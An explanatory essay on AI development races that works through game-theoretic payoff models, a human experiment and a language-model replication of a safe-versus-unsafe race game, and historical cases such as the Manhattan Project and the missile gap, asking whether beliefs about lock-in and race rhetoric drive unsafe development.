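A larger prize does matter if developers previously earned most of their income from the market. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs needed to calculate how large the prize must be to change which approach is favored. Suppose a race lasts 100 steps, and the market pays 4 per step, or 400 in total. Safety precautions cost 1 per step. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, but they run a 60% risk of disaster and outsiders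 catch them in 10% of steps. If each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, the payoffs favor safe work when the prize is below about 46 and unsafe work when it is larger.

In this model, unsafe work takes over once the prize is only about a ninth as large as the market. A company that expects market leadership to be worth more than that is already past the threshold, and a belief in lock-in would not make it any less careful. Expecting the race to end sooner has the same effect as expecting a bigger prize, because only the prize divided by the length of the race (B/W) matters.

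In the 2013 model, by contrast, a company that comes to believe in lock-in can become less careful because losing then looks worse compared with winning. In Han and colleagues' model, losers never get any of the prize, so the belief can't make losing look any worse. Han and colleagues ran their simulations with B at 10,000. Cimpeanu and colleagues used the same value to study races in which a few developers compete with far more rivals than the others do, and found that this unevenness made unsafe work less common.

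### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into an online game. Participants played in pairs, each as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds.

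Players earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, and they earned more by choosing Unsafe. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum risk was 60%, for example, someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

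This makes it very attractive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round game with a 60% maximum risk, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 points after allowing for the risk. With a 90% maximum risk, the figure is still about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han changed only the maximum risk. The table gives the size of each group and how often its members chose Unsafe. The last two columns exclude three people, and the figures for choices also exclude the first round.

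| Maximum risk | Participants | When they played | Unsafe choices | From South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | November 2024 to July 2025 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | June to July 2024 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 138 | August to October 2024 | 56% | 43% |

Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others. However, the groups played at different times and came from different countries. In an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

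The 2026 paper's version of the evolutionary model predicts a much sharper response. According to the reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the model's main setting implies Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match people's behaviour only by assuming that players choose and copy with a lot of random error.

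The other player's last choice mattered more than the level of risk. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same more than doubled, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, because both depended on what had happened earlier in the game.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to increase a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113). Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe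 is how players get ahead.

The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of the lock-in belief, because everyone competed for the same 100 points and the loser never got any of them. A setback also hurt only the person who took the risk, so there was no shared catastrophe. The results suggest that people in a winner-take-all race respond to what their rivals do, but the experiment did not test whether they would be more careful if the loser got something.

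Researchers could test that by giving the winner 60 points and the loser 40. In the nine-round game with a 60% maximum risk, choosing Unsafe once against a careful rival would then raise a player's expected earnings by only about 7 points, compared with 44 under the current rules. If players were just as reckless with the smaller gap, that would be good evidence that the gap doesn't drive their recklessness. To test the belief itself, researchers could keep the current rules and tell only some players that the winner would also decide the rules of later games.

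Fernández Domingos and Han cite several experiments on contests outside AI in which people often took more risks when more of the reward went to the winner, or when they were unlikely to win. They add that the effect depends on the details of the contest. However, people playing for small sums may not behave like leaders who think they are deciding the future.

### Language models in the same race

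Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, again with a prize of 100 points throughout, and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also varied much more among themselves. When all the games were sorted into eleven common patterns of play, people appeared in every pattern, while nearly all of the games by Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two.

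Each model played an executive with one of six short descriptions. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human participants completed a gambling task before the race to measure their willingness to take risks, and their results had almost no relation to how they played.

Pham and colleagues also wrote descriptions of what the executive believed about the race. In some, the executive thought rival firms did better through mutual restraint, and in others that each firm could gain only at the others' expense. Comparing the two comes close to testing the lock-in belief, but they report detailed results only for the descriptions of risk-taking. A prompt in which the executive believes that the winner will control the future would be easy to write, but models follow such instructions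 so readily that a large effect would be weak evidence of what people with the same belief would do.

It is also unclear how well the models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. If a model can't work out its expected payoffs, its choices don't come from weighing the prize against the risk.

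### Races against rivals who weren't racing

In the Second World War, a mistaken belief about a rival helped start one of the largest weapons projects in history. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) draws its account mainly from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and from *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging an American atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard feared that Hitler would get a monopoly on the bomb.

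According to Belfield, Germany decided against a full atomic bomb programme in June 1942. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project kept growing and cost 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year.

Szilard thought that a German monopoly on the atomic bomb would be a catastrophe and that Germany might be close to one. He was wrong only about how close Germany was. The case is therefore good evidence that people will race if they think a dangerous rival is racing too, but we can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of thinking the winner would dominate everyone else. Ellsberg writes that the scientists feared even a temporary German monopoly, so they didn't need to believe in permanent lock-in to join the bomb project.

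Little changed in the Manhattan Project when the reason for the race disappeared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. Belfield says he was the only scientist who did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the others went on to test the bomb in July. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, but many had joined because of the German threat. A race may continue after people stop holding the belief that started it, in which case correcting the belief late would have little effect.

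The missile race of the late 1950s, which grew out of American fear of a "missile gap", followed a similar course. American intelligence agencies expected a Soviet force that could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. When that force turned out not to exist, the United States did not slow its own programme. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "countering an illusory threat". The secrecy of their work had helped to sustain the mistake. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap existed, but their views had little influence, and the government classified the corrected estimate above top secret.

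Belfield thinks these mistakes may have brought forward the atomic bomb by about a decade and long-range missiles by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened without the mistakes. The fear of being behind had some basis, since the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile more than a year before the United States did.

Two examples can't show that people usually overestimate their rivals, and Belfield told a commenter that he meant them as a cautionary tale rather than a general pattern. He also mentions that American officials underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need a decade to build an atomic bomb when it took four years after the war. Another commenter argued that the scientists had been right to join the project, given what they knew and how terrible a Nazi bomb would have been. Belfield agreed that their choice was defensible at the start.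 A government could reason similarly about AI, thinking it unlikely that China is racing for superintelligence but deciding that it can't take the chance.

### Can talk of a race start one?

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the American mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". His claim was false, but it helped persuade the United States to build real missiles. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about similar effects in AI. Fernández Domingos and Han cite them for the point that race rhetoric can undermine cooperation on responsible development.

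Whether talk can start a race depends on which game the rivals are in. In the harsher version of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state holds back only if it is at least about 72% confident that its rival will too. Suppose it is 80% confident, and a speech by the rival's president about winning the AI race lowers that to 60%. The state will now race, although nobody has built anything new. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would already have been racing, so the speech would make no difference.

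Some experimental evidence suggests that wording matters, but it comes from a language model. Pham and colleagues presented the same game to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through eight stories. The model never chose Unsafe in the story about technology, but chose it up to about a third of the time in others. However, it failed a test of whether it understood the game, and most of the differences between stories disappeared when the researchers swapped the letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe. No one seems to have run an experiment with people that describes the game as a race to only half of the participants.

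A government can also make things worse by saying that it is winning. In October 1961, the American official Roswell Gilpatric revealed in a speech that the United States knew there was no missile gap. Nine days later, the Soviet Union carried out the largest nuclear test in history. Khrushchev had announced the test four days before Gilpatric spoke, so it can't have been a response to the speech, although Belfield suggests it was. The speech may still have damaged relations, since Belfield also suggests that Soviet leaders took it as a deliberate humiliation.

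The main objection to blaming rhetoric is that keeping quiet doesn't remove a real rivalry. If China and the United States both want the most capable AI for military and commercial reasons, they will compete whatever their leaders call it. Silence doesn't necessarily build trust either. Germany never boasted about an atomic bomb, but the scientists who had fled Hitler feared one anyway, because they knew how capable German physicists were and couldn't find out what they were working on.
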